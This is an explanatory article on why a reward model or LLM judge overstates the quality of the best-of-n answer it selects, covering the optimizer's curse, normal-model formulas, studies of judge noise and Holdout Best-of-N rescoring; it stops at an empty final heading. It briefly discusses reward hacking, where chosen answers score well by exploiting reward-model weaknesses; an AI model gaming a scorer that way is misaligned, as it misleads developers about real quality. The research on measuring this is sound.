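# Grading best-of-n outputs with the reward model that selected them

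## Why does the selecting reward model overrate the answer it picks?

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get a better answer from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest rating. The scorer is usually a reward model, a separate model that developers train to give each answer a quality score. The method requires no retraining of the language model, and Sriraman and Block (2026) note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that it is common in practice.

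In best-of-n sampling, the reward model's average score for the answers it picks usually overstates how good they are. Reward models err in both directions, and an answer scored too high is more likely to be picked than an equally good answer scored too low. The scores of the picked answers therefore contain more upward error than scores in general.

### Reward models and the selection step

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard way to train a reward model. For each prompt, a person, another language model or an automatic check marks the better of two answers. Training then adjusts the reward model until its scores predict these choices as well as possible. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula turns them into a probability:

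P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A one-point lead corresponds to a preference probability of about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change any of the predictions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore warns that the absolute value of a reward has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning.

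Reward models often make mistakes. Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 of them, mostly by checking whether they gave the top score to the one good answer among four. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best reward model averaged 84 out of 100, but only 66 on prompts with a precise instruction, such as a ban on a certain letter.

In best-of-n sampling, the language model draws n answers y₁, …, yₙ independently for a prompt x. The reward model computes a score r(x, yᵢ) for each, and the system keeps the answer with the highest score (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*).

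A chatbot can use a reward model to choose which answer to show. Developers also use reward scores to filter training data, keeping high-scoring outputs for the next round of training. In programming and similar work, a scorer chooses among finished attempts at a task. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the technical report on two Nvidia models, describes a method in which copies of a model work in parallel and the same model then compares their attempts in pairs and selects one. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) covers tasks where a verifier can score every attempt and only the best solution matters. If such a verifier measures exactly what counts, its score for the winner is correct, but a reward model is not guaranteed to measure exactly what counts.

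The selector is the scorer that picks the answer, and the evaluator is what grades it afterwards. True quality is what the grade should measure, such as correctness for an arithmetic problem or careful human preference for a condolence letter. If someone reports the reward model's own score for the answer it picked, the same model is both selector and evaluator.

Reward scores have no natural zero, so comparing them with true quality requires a common scale. Suppose we convert the scores so that, among unselected answers of any given true quality, the average converted score equals that quality. Same-scorer inflation is the average amount by which the chosen answer's converted score still exceeds its true quality.

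### Scoring noise and stable error

Write q for the true quality of an answer. The score it receives on one occasion is then

score = q + b + e

where b is stable error, which recurs each time the scorer rates that answer, and e is scoring noise, which changes from one scoring to the next. A reward model that overrates long answers will overrate the same long answer tomorrow; that belongs to b. A language-model judge that gives an essay 7 on one run and 8 on the next shows e at work.

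Whether stable or random error dominates depends on the scorer. A standard reward model produces a single, deterministic reward for each answer (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, 2026), so practically all of its error is stable. Shah and Li (2026) analyse a judge whose scores vary at random in *Holdout Best-of-N*. With such a judge, the highest observed score can rise with n even when every candidate has the same average score, because selection picks out unusually high draws. They add that the judge's average may also disagree with human preference, which is stable error.

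A reward model can overrate the answer it picks even when its scores contain no random noise. The language model draws a fresh set of answers for every prompt, and by chance some of them have features that the reward model overrates, which makes them more likely to be picked. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme example outside language modelling, in which a straight-line model predicts the outcomes of treatments numbered from 0 to 1. The model's error on past data can be made arbitrarily small, yet its highest prediction is for treatment 1, where the real outcome is zero. The entire predicted benefit is therefore false, even though the analysts split their data to guard against chance errors.

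### Four answers, worked by hand

In this example, a reward model scores four answers, A to D, with errors of +6, −3, +1 and −4 points on a 100-point scale, which average zero. In the first case, all four answers have a true quality of 60. In the second, true quality ranges from 54 to 66 and still averages 60.

| Answer | Error | True quality, case 1 | Score, case 1 | True quality, case 2 | Score, case 2 |
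|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | 60 | 66 | 62 | 68 |
| B | −3 | 60 | 57 | 54 | 51 |
| C | +1 | 60 | 61 | 58 | 59 |
| D | −4 | 60 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
| Average | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In case 1 the system picks A and reports 66. A randomly chosen answer would have scored 60 on average, so best-of-4 appears to gain six points, but the real gain is zero because all four answers are equally good. Different scoring errors would change the apparent gain but could not make it negative, because the highest of four scores cannot be below their average. Scoring A again would give about 60 if the six points were noise, and 66 if they were stable error.

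In case 2 the system picks A again, this time with a score of 68. A's true quality is 62, two points above the average, so selection helped somewhat. The reported gain is eight points, but six of those are error. Answer D, the best of the four, lost because A's score was six points too high. Even without its own error of −4, D would have scored only 66.

That is one of 24 ways to assign the same four errors to the four answers of case 2. Averaged over all 24 (splitting the single tie evenly), the winner has a true quality of 63.4 and a score of 67.3, so the real gain is 3.4 points and the inflation is 3.9. The inflation is smaller than the six points of case 1 because a good answer can now win because of its true quality, sometimes even with a score that is too low.

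### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts knew of this problem before it came up with language models. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that projects chosen through careful analysis tend to disappoint because the option with the highest estimate will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

The argument takes a few lines, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, writes out. Let μᵢ be the true value of option i and Vᵢ its estimate, and let the estimates be unbiased, so that the average of Vᵢ over repeated estimation is μᵢ. Let i\* be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then Vᵢ\* ≥ Vⱼ, because i\* has the highest estimate, and μᵢ\* ≤ μⱼ, because j has the highest true value. Together these give

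Vᵢ\* − μᵢ\* ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ

The right-hand side averages zero because j depends only on the true values and the estimate of a fixed option is unbiased. The left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen option, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors sometimes rank a different option first.

The winner's score is too high on average even when each individual estimate is unbiased. "Unbiased" means that many estimates of an option with a known value would average out to that value. A person reading the winner's score instead starts from a high estimate and infers an unknown value. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation of the option's value, which pulls high estimates down, and then choose the option with the highest adjusted estimate.

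When all options are worth the same and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by an expected 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options and 1.03 with four. The size of this overestimate also depends on how the errors are correlated. Suppose there are two equally good options, each as likely to get an estimate that is too high as one that is too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and an option with a high estimate then wins. If the errors always coincide, the chance is 50% and the winner's estimate is right on average. Similarly, an error that raises a reward model's scores for every answer to a prompt equally cannot affect which answer it picks. The selected answer is overrated because of errors that differ between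 answers to the same prompt.

Smith and Winkler also let the true values differ, but a fault in their simulation made the original figures understate the problem. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced those figures. When the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation of error apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is still 0.54 standard deviations (originally reported as 0.22). At a spacing of three standard deviations, the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

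A related idea in the auction literature is the winner's curse. When several bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and may overpay. According to *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, Capen, Clapp and Campbell gave this explanation in 1971 for the poor returns on offshore oil leases. The optimizer's curse requires only one decision-maker comparing several options, with no rivals or price, though recent work on language models often calls it the winner's curse as well.

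*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in systems where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better on a small set of test items. These systems choose between instructions rather than answers, and the error comes largely from having few items. The final score on the items used for selection exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points with 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

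This kind of inflation can also distort comparisons. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) set up two systems with identical true performance and let one try more variants than the other. Both systems' scores were inflated because each system's best variant was scored on the same data used to choose it. The inflation was larger for the system with more variants, so that system falsely appeared better.

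### An overstated score and a worse answer

A best-of-n score can be inflated even when selection has improved the answer. The score is inflated if it exceeds the chosen answer's true quality, while selection has backfired only if that answer is worse than one taken without selection. Subtracting five points from every score would change the gap between the reported score and true quality without changing which answer is chosen. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing treatments from randomized experiments, makes a similar distinction between how far the winner's estimate lies from its true mean and whether the experimenter picked the best treatment.

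As in case 2 above, current judges can overstate the score of the answer they pick while still bringing a real improvement. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its choices with reference labels. Choosing by the judge's score beat choosing at random, but it captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. Selection depends on how well the scores match the labels among answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27, compared with 0.47 across the whole data set. Inflation can also grow with hardly any change in quality. When Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, let a judge choose among 16 programs instead of taking one, the unit-test pass rate went from 0.27 to 0.29, while the gap between the judge's pass rate and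 the unit-test pass rate widened from 0.20 to 0.588.

Sriraman and Block's result is another reason not to dismiss selection. They prove that, under mild conditions, a properly tuned best-of-n is optimal for win-rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that the chosen answer wins. They also find that best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the chosen answers score well by exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, without being better.

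Accuracy can actually fall as n grows, and Yano and colleagues work out when this happens for problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. Going from one answer to two helps if a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. At very large n, accuracy depends on whether correct or incorrect answers have the more extreme high scores. Accuracy can therefore improve steadily, dip and then recover, rise and then fall, or decline from the start.

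The rise followed by a fall is the treacherous one. With normally distributed scores it occurs when correct answers have the higher average score (μ_c > μ_w) but incorrect answers have the wider spread (σ_w > σ_c). Setting the typical top scores of the two groups equal gives a rough turning point:

n\* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If correct answers lead by one point on average and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the turning point comes at about 7 answers. With a lead of two points, it comes at about 3,000. A team sampling 16 answers per prompt could therefore be well past the turning point with one reward model and far short of it with another. The team couldn't tell from the selector's own score, because the expected highest score never falls as the sample grows, even when accuracy is falling.

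## How large is the inflation, and how does it grow with n?

The inflation for a prompt depends on how much the scores of its answers vary and how much of that variation reflects real differences in quality. When quality and error both follow normal distributions, a short formula gives the inflation for any n. Reward models fit this formula imperfectly, and the mismatch matters most at the very high scores that best-of-n selects.

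### The normal model

Consider all the answers a language model might write to one prompt. Let their true quality q vary around a mean m, and let each answer's score be

s = q + ε

where ε is the total error, stable error plus scoring noise. Suppose that q and ε are independent and normal and that ε averages zero. The variance of the scores is then Var(q) + Var(ε), and the within-prompt reliability R is the share that comes from quality:

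R = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(ε))

The highest of n independent scores is on average k(n) standard deviations above the mean, where k(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The selector's scores therefore show an average gain of sd(s) · k(n) over a single unselected answer.

The true gain depends on how much quality to expect behind a winning score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that under these assumptions the expected quality is m + R(s − m). With R = 0.5, an answer that scores 20 points above the prompt's average is, on average, 10 points better than average. For the winner this gives

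reported gain = sd(s) · k(n)

true gain = R · sd(s) · k(n)

inflation = (1 − R) · sd(s) · k(n)

The table shows the result when the scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| n | k(n) | Reported gain | True gain, R = 0.5 | Inflation, R = 0.5 | True gain, R = 0.8 | Inflation, R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 10.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 8.2 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 17.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 14.1 | 3.5 |
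| 64 | 2.34 | 23.4 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 18.8 | 4.7 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 28.3 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 22.6 | 5.7 |

The inflated fraction of the reported gain is 1 − R at every n, which is half when R = 0.5 and a fifth when R = 0.8. The absolute excess and the true gain both grow with n, so in this model a larger n always produces a better answer and a more exaggerated score.

The inflation grows slowly with n. According to *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls* (2019), k(n) appears to have no closed form for general n, but it approaches √(2 ln n) for large n. That approximation is too high at the sample sizes people use, giving 1.67 instead of 1.03 for n = 4 and 3.33 instead of 2.83 for n = 256. A correction term in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) lowers the second figure to 2.87. Going from 4 answers to 32 doubles the inflation, and doubling it again would take more than 30,000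 answers. If the normal model holds, a team that samples a few dozen answers per prompt already has most of the inflation it is ever likely to see.

Real differences in quality reduce the inflation, as in the four-answer example, but the table hides this effect because it changes R while holding the spread of scores fixed. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and only the spread of quality changes. At n = 16, the inflation is 17.7 points if all answers are equally good, 12.5 if quality varies as much as the errors do, and 7.9 if it varies twice as much. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves a general version of this for competing models with accumulating scores. The inflation is therefore largest when a language model writes nearly the same answer every time, provided the reward model's errors still differ between the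 versions.

### A test of the formula

Hu and Tang derive the same formula for systems that rewrite their own instructions, and they check it against data. When K rewritten instructions compete, their Proposition 1 puts the expected overstatement of the winner's gain at

(1 − h²) · σ · κ(K) + E[c]

Here h² is the reliability among the competing rewrites, σ is the standard deviation of their measured gains, and κ(K) is the same expected maximum as k(n). The extra term c is an error that all the rewrites share because each is compared with the same current instruction on the same items. It averages zero on a fresh set of items.

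For the check, they picked winners on a small set of items, measured them again on held-out items, and compared the winners' advantage over the average rewrite on the two sets. With 16 items, the held-out advantage was between 1% and 51% of the original advantage, depending on the setting. The formula that assumes normally distributed effects predicted this ratio with a mean absolute error of 0.064. Using the actual distribution cut the error to 0.034, because the normal assumption overstates reliability when a few rewrites are catastrophically bad.

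In complete runs, the formula was accurate on average but not in every case. For first-round winners chosen on 16 items, the mean overstatement was 9.1 points and the formula predicted 9.0. For one task, however, the overstatement was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, and for another it was 1.9 against 5.9, though each of these means came from only four to six winners. The formula therefore gives a fair estimate of the typical overstatement, but subtracting its output from a single result would be risky.

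### The general identity

The normal curve is not essential to the argument. For one prompt, let g(s) be the average true quality of all answers that would receive score s, or E[q | s, prompt]. If the language model draws its answers independently, the losing scores carry no further information about the winner's quality once its own score is known. Writing s\* for the winning score,

inflation = average of s\* − g(s\*)

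In the normal model, the gap s − g(s) equals (1 − R)(s − m), so it is zero at the average score m and rises linearly with s. If g(s) = s at every score, the scorer is calibrated within the prompt, and the inflation is zero for every n.

This does not contradict Smith and Winkler's finding that the option with the highest unbiased estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated. Calibration reverses the condition for unbiasedness, requiring that answers scoring 70 have an average quality of 70. Only a scorer without error can be both unbiased and calibrated. In the normal model, the calibrated version of a score s is m + R(s − m), where m is the prompt average. If m = 60 and R = 0.5, a score of 80 becomes 70. This shrinkage doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n still picks the same answer, but the best answers now score below their true quality on average.

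The identity requires independent draws. If an agent writes each attempt after reading the previous ones, or if the candidates come from models of differing ability, the losing scores may contain information about the winner, and calibration on individual answers no longer guarantees an unbiased figure.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a version of the identity that depends only on ranks. They replace each score with its quantile u, the fraction of answers to the same prompt that score lower, and let Q(u) be the average quality at that quantile. The expected quality of the chosen answer is then

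V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

As n grows, the weight n · uⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards the highest quantiles. The chosen answer's average quantile is n/(n + 1), which is the 80th percentile for n = 4, the 94th for n = 16 and above the 99th for n = 256. Good calibration at ordinary scores therefore helps little when n is large.

### Why reward models are not calibrated within prompts

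Training on comparisons does nothing to make a reward model calibrated in this sense. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) notes that the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so training leaves an arbitrary constant added to all the scores for each prompt. Even simple ways of combining reward models can then fail, because the lower of two models' scores is meaningless if their constants differ. The paper addresses this with a training penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

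The same reward score can mean quite different things on different prompts and data sets. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found that between 34% and 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores on one data set lay between prompts, while human ratings of the same answers showed practically no such differences. Training on comparisons cannot fully explain this, because three of the six models were trained on ratings of individual answers. For five of the six models, a score cut-off that kept 30% of the answers in part of another data set kept 46% to 60% of the answers in this one.

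These offsets partly reflect real differences in answer quality, though. On data where some prompts attracted better answers, subtracting each prompt's average score made the reward models worse at picking good answers from the whole collection. In best-of-n, subtracting the average score of a prompt's answers doesn't change which one is chosen, and it removes the offset from the reported gain.

The size of one reward point is also set by convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry formula follows from assuming that the noise in each comparison has a logistic distribution with a scale of one. A reward point is therefore a unit of log-odds. It measures how predictably raters choose one answer over another, which may differ from how much better that answer is. For example, raters may agree almost unanimously that a correctly spelled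 letter beats the same letter with a typo, even if the difference in quality is small. Gao and colleagues ran into this problem when they generated training comparisons that always favoured the better answer. The reward models learned badly calibrated probabilities, so the researchers had to rescale the scores before comparing them with true quality.

Even when scores are matched perfectly to quality across a large collection of prompts, the chosen answers can be overrated. Suppose half the prompts are hard, and every answer to them has quality 30, while the other half are easy, and every answer to them has quality 70.

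| Prompt | Score (each equally likely) | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30 or 50 | 30 |
| Easy | 50 or 70 | 70 |

Across all prompts, the scorer is perfectly calibrated, since answers that score 30, 50 and 70 have average qualities of 30, 50 and 70. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71. But all answers to the same prompt are equally good, so the scores can't identify a better one. With best-of-4, the average winning score is 58.75 and the average quality is still 50, an inflation of 8.75 points that an overall calibration check would not detect.

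Another difficulty is that high scores are rare in the data used for training and checking. At n = 512 the typical winner is in the top 0.2% of answers to its prompt, so a check on 1,000 ordinary answers would include about two like it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* attributes the failure of accurate models to choosing the highest prediction, which favors cases where the model performs much worse than it did on past data.

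In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, answer school mathematics problems and used a reward model to choose among up to 512 attempts. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. When they trained a second network to recognise typical answers and lowered the scores of unusual ones, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1% at n = 512. This supports the idea that unfamiliar answers caused much of the decline.

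### What "too high" means

A raw reward has no absolute meaning, so inflation has to be measured on a scale that people can check. Where quality means correctness, the reward can be converted into a probability of being correct. Otherwise, win rate is a natural choice, because a Bradley–Terry reward model already predicts it. If the chosen answer scores two points higher than an unselected answer to the same prompt, the model predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 70% of the time, the inflation is 18 percentage points. Any arbitrary constant in the prompt's rewards cancels out, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores.

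Whether the inflation rises or falls with n also depends on the unit, so a report of either trend should include it. Suppose R = 0.5 and reward scores have a standard deviation of two points. When the average leads are converted into win rates, the forecast at n = 4 is about 89% and the true figure is 74%, a gap of 15 percentage points. At n = 256 the two are 99.7% and 94%, a gap of only about 5 percentage points. Over the same range, the excess in reward points nearly triples.

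### Landesberg's study of within-prompt scores

Landesberg found a milder version of the hard-and-easy example in real data. GPT-5's scores matched the reference labels much better across all answers than among answers to the same prompt. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and the answers came from two sizes of Llama model under similar instructions. About 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels came from differences between prompts. Much of the overall agreement therefore reflected differences in average answer quality between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to one prompt.

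The normal model comes close to predicting the 21% of the possible gain that this judge captured. A perfect selector gains sd(q) · k(n), and an imperfect one gains √R times as much, where √R is the within-prompt correlation between score and quality. The captured share should therefore equal that correlation. Landesberg's results for five more judges, on a sample of 500 prompts, allow a comparison:

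| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| GPT-5 (5,000 prompts) | 0.47 | 0.27 | 21% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns agree to within about six percentage points for every judge, and the overall correlation is always higher than both. This agreement did not hold in a pilot with only 24 prompts, where all four answers came from the same model. The within-prompt correlation there was 0.29, but the judge captured just 2% of the possible gain.

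Ties account for some of the loss. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, the captured share rose from 21% to 61% on the same pairs. That advantage vanished in a stricter trial in which the judges compared all four answers with one another. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12% that way and 26% with ordinary scores. Recalibrating the scores with a monotonic curve raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the captured share almost unchanged, because such a curve cannot reorder the answers.

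Landesberg measured how well the judge selects. He did not measure how much its scores overstate the winners, but his figures allow a rough estimate. Squaring the within-prompt correlation gives a reliability of about 0.07. The judge also compresses differences, so when two labels for the same prompt differ by 10 points, its scores differ by 1.8 on average. Stretching the scores to undo this compression would stretch their errors too, and about 93% of the reported gain would then be inflation. On the judge's original scale, the same figures imply that a 10-point lead corresponds to about 4 points of real quality, so about 60% of the gain is inflation. The reference labels also contain errors, which make both estimates of inflation somewhat too high.

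### When the errors are not normal

In the normal model, the inflated fraction of the reported gain is the same for every n, because the gap between score and expected quality grows in proportion to the score. This is no longer true when quality has a ceiling. An answer to a mathematics problem cannot be better than correct, but the highest score can keep rising with n, so eventually all further reported gain is inflation.

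The score itself grows faster with n when its distribution has heavier tails, meaning more frequent extreme values. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) bounds the chosen answer's reward by order (log n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The bound grows like √(log n) for normal scores (θ = 2) and like log n for scores with exponential tails (θ = 1).

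Heavy tails in the errors also change what a high score says about quality. Gui and colleagues work this out for quality with a fixed upper limit and errors independent of it:

- With normal errors, expected quality keeps rising towards the limit as the score increases.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off below the limit. Beyond that point a higher score brings no improvement.
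- With still heavier tails, such as those of a Student-t distribution, it eventually falls back to the average of unselected answers.

The last result arises because, if huge errors are fairly common, a huge error is the most likely explanation for a huge score, whether the answer is good or bad. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result without assuming a limit on quality. They also examined the scores of two reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. Starling 7B's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, for example, looked approximately normal. This suggests that the errors have light tails as well, but Kwa and colleagues caution that errors are probably not independent of quality.

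Even normally distributed errors can cause harm if they depend on answer quality. If poor answers have a wider spread of errors than good ones, they more often get the large positive errors that very high scores require, so the top scores increasingly belong to poor answers. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, this made the chosen answers worse than random ones. A scorer in one of the failing simulations still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. If the best answers instead have the widest spread of errors, selection keeps finding better answers, but their scores still exceed their quality by a growing amount.

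Experiments show that the normal model does fail at large n. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They fitted the true reward of the chosen answer with

d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

For large n, the normal model's gain is nearly proportional to d, which corresponds to β = 0. The fitted curves bend downwards and peak at d = α/(2β), while the smaller reward models' own scores keep rising roughly linearly with d. So one part of the inflation grows like the normal model's, another part grows with d², and the inflated fraction increases with n. The researchers fitted the formula on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for samples of up to 60,000.

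An outright decline in accuracy seems to be uncommon at smaller n. Gui and colleagues looked at 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct more often than average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, the success rate peaked at n = 2 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at n = 32. With three others, selection lowered the success rate from the start, and by 8 to 17 points at n = 32.

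A test with 32 answers per prompt can miss a fault that matters at larger n. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the expected quality of the selected answer by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the full range of quality. For a fault in the top 0.1% of scores, this limit is about 3% of the range at n = 32 and 23% at n = 256.

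## Can scoring the answer again with the same judge remove the inflation?

Scoring the chosen answer again removes the inflation caused by scoring noise, but not the inflation caused by the judge's consistent errors. The noise in a fresh score averages zero, but a judge that overrated the answer for its length will do so again.

A standard reward model is deterministic, so rescoring its choice gives the same score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that this also hinders improving its scores by sampling several and combining them. Rescoring can help only with a judge whose scores vary, such as a language model that writes an assessment and then a number.

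### How much of a judge's error is noise?

Some judges are very noisy. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), three language models each judged answers to MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, three times. The most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models 50 times which of two good answers was better, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. Setting the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero reduced the inconsistency but didn't eliminate it. Yagubyan varied the order of the two answers, so some reversals probably reflect a preference for whichever came first.

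Other judges give nearly identical scores on every run and are still wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each on a 100-point scale. Llama-3-8B gave identical scores on all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet the correlation with the average of nine human raters was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen, even though the raters agreed closely with one another. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so these figures may not carry over to stronger judges and better answers.

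*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, found a standard deviation of about 0.05 when one judge scored the same output ten times. Across three different judges, it was between 0.10 and 0.22, depending on the metric. Part of the disagreement between judges is a constant offset, which would not affect selection, but rerunning one judge clearly misses most of the disagreement.

The normal model shows what rescoring can recover. Suppose a judge's scores for one prompt have a variance of 100, of which 50 comes from quality, 25 from stable error and 25 from noise. The system scores each of 16 answers J times and picks the one with the highest average.

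| Scores averaged per answer (J) | Gain in the winning score | Gain in a fresh score | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.7 | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 15.9 | 14.7 | 9.8 |
| Unlimited | 15.3 | 15.3 | 10.2 |

With one score per answer, the winning score overstates the gain by 8.8 points, and a fresh score removes half of that. Averaging more scores per answer improves the choices and reduces total inflation. But the inflation that remains after a fresh score grows from 4.4 points to 5.1, because with less noise, the selection depends more on the judge's stable preferences.

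### Choosing with some scores and grading with the rest

If every answer already has several scores, some of them can choose the winner while the others grade it. Holdout Best-of-N, the method that Shah and Li propose, works on a table with one row per answer and K columns of scores. All but one of the columns choose, the remaining column grades the winner, and the columns rotate until each has done the grading once. Here is an example with K = 3:

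| Answer | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7.7 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7.0 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 |

- Scores 1 and 2 choose A, with an average of 8.5, and score 3 grades it 6.
- Scores 2 and 3 choose A, with an average of 7.5, and score 1 grades it 8.
- Scores 3 and 1 choose B, with an average of 7.5, and score 2 grades it 6.

The Holdout estimate is the average of the three grades, 6.7. Averaging the winning scores instead would give 7.8. The Holdout estimate never uses a score to grade a choice that the score influenced. It is therefore correct on average if the scores are independent and each answer's scores have the same distribution in every round, though it can be well off for any single table.

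The 6.7 estimates the value of choosing by the average of two scores. It is not a grade for answer A, since one rotation chose B. Choosing by the average of three scores may have a lower value, so the 6.7 is not a safe lower bound for it. In one of Shah and Li's examples, two answers have mean scores of 0 and 0.5, and the noise is either +1 or −1 with equal probability. Choosing by a single score finds the better answer 75% of the time, but choosing by the average of two scores finds it only 69% of the time.

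The same table also works for smaller values of n. From a pool of four answers, the method can estimate best-of-2 by averaging over all six pairs. The lowest-ranked answer wins none of the pairs, and the others win one, two and three in ascending order. Tied answers have to split their wins equally, because always keeping the first would favour answers that appear earlier in the list. This matters in cases like Landesberg's study, where the GPT-5 judge often gave two answers to the same prompt the same score.

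### Why the last score cannot do both jobs

Shah and Li prove that, without further assumptions about how the scores are distributed, a policy that chooses with J scores can be evaluated without bias from K scores per answer exactly when J is less than K. So a team that has three scores per answer and uses all three to choose cannot also get an unbiased estimate from those scores.

Splitting the columns shows that J < K is enough. A small case shows why J = K fails. Suppose a judge gives each of two answers one pass-or-fail score. Answer 1 passes with probability p, answer 2 always fails, and a coin toss settles ties. Answer 1 wins whenever it passes and half the time when it fails, so its chance of winning is (1 + p)/2. Its average score is p, while answer 2 contributes nothing. The value of the policy is therefore

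p(1 + p)/2 = p/2 + p²/2

The only informative entry in the table is answer 1's single score. An estimate based on that score is u after a pass and v after a fail, so its average is pu + (1 − p)v. This average is linear in p, so it cannot match a formula containing p² at every value of p.

The general proof works the same way. With K scores per answer, the average of any estimate is a polynomial in p of degree at most K. The value of a policy that uses J scores has degree J + 1, because it is the chance of winning, which depends on J scores, multiplied by the winner's average score.

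Grading the winner with one fresh score avoids the problem, because the theorem covers only estimates from a fixed table of scores. Only the winner needs the extra score. With 16 answers and three scores each, choosing takes 48 scorings and grading takes one more. The total is 49, compared with 64 if every answer were scored a fourth time.

Shah and Li's simulations suggest that using the extra scorings on the winner is efficient. They simulated pools of eight answers and a policy that chooses using one score per answer. Reporting the winning score itself gave a typical error (root mean square) of 0.83. Rotating through a full table of eight scores per answer cut this to 0.14 but took 64 scorings. Choosing once and then scoring only the winner seven more times gave an error of 0.27 with 15 scorings. For the same total number of scorings spread over many pools, rescoring only the winner had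 about 20% less variance than using the full table, not counting the compute needed to generate the answers.

### The price of removing the bias

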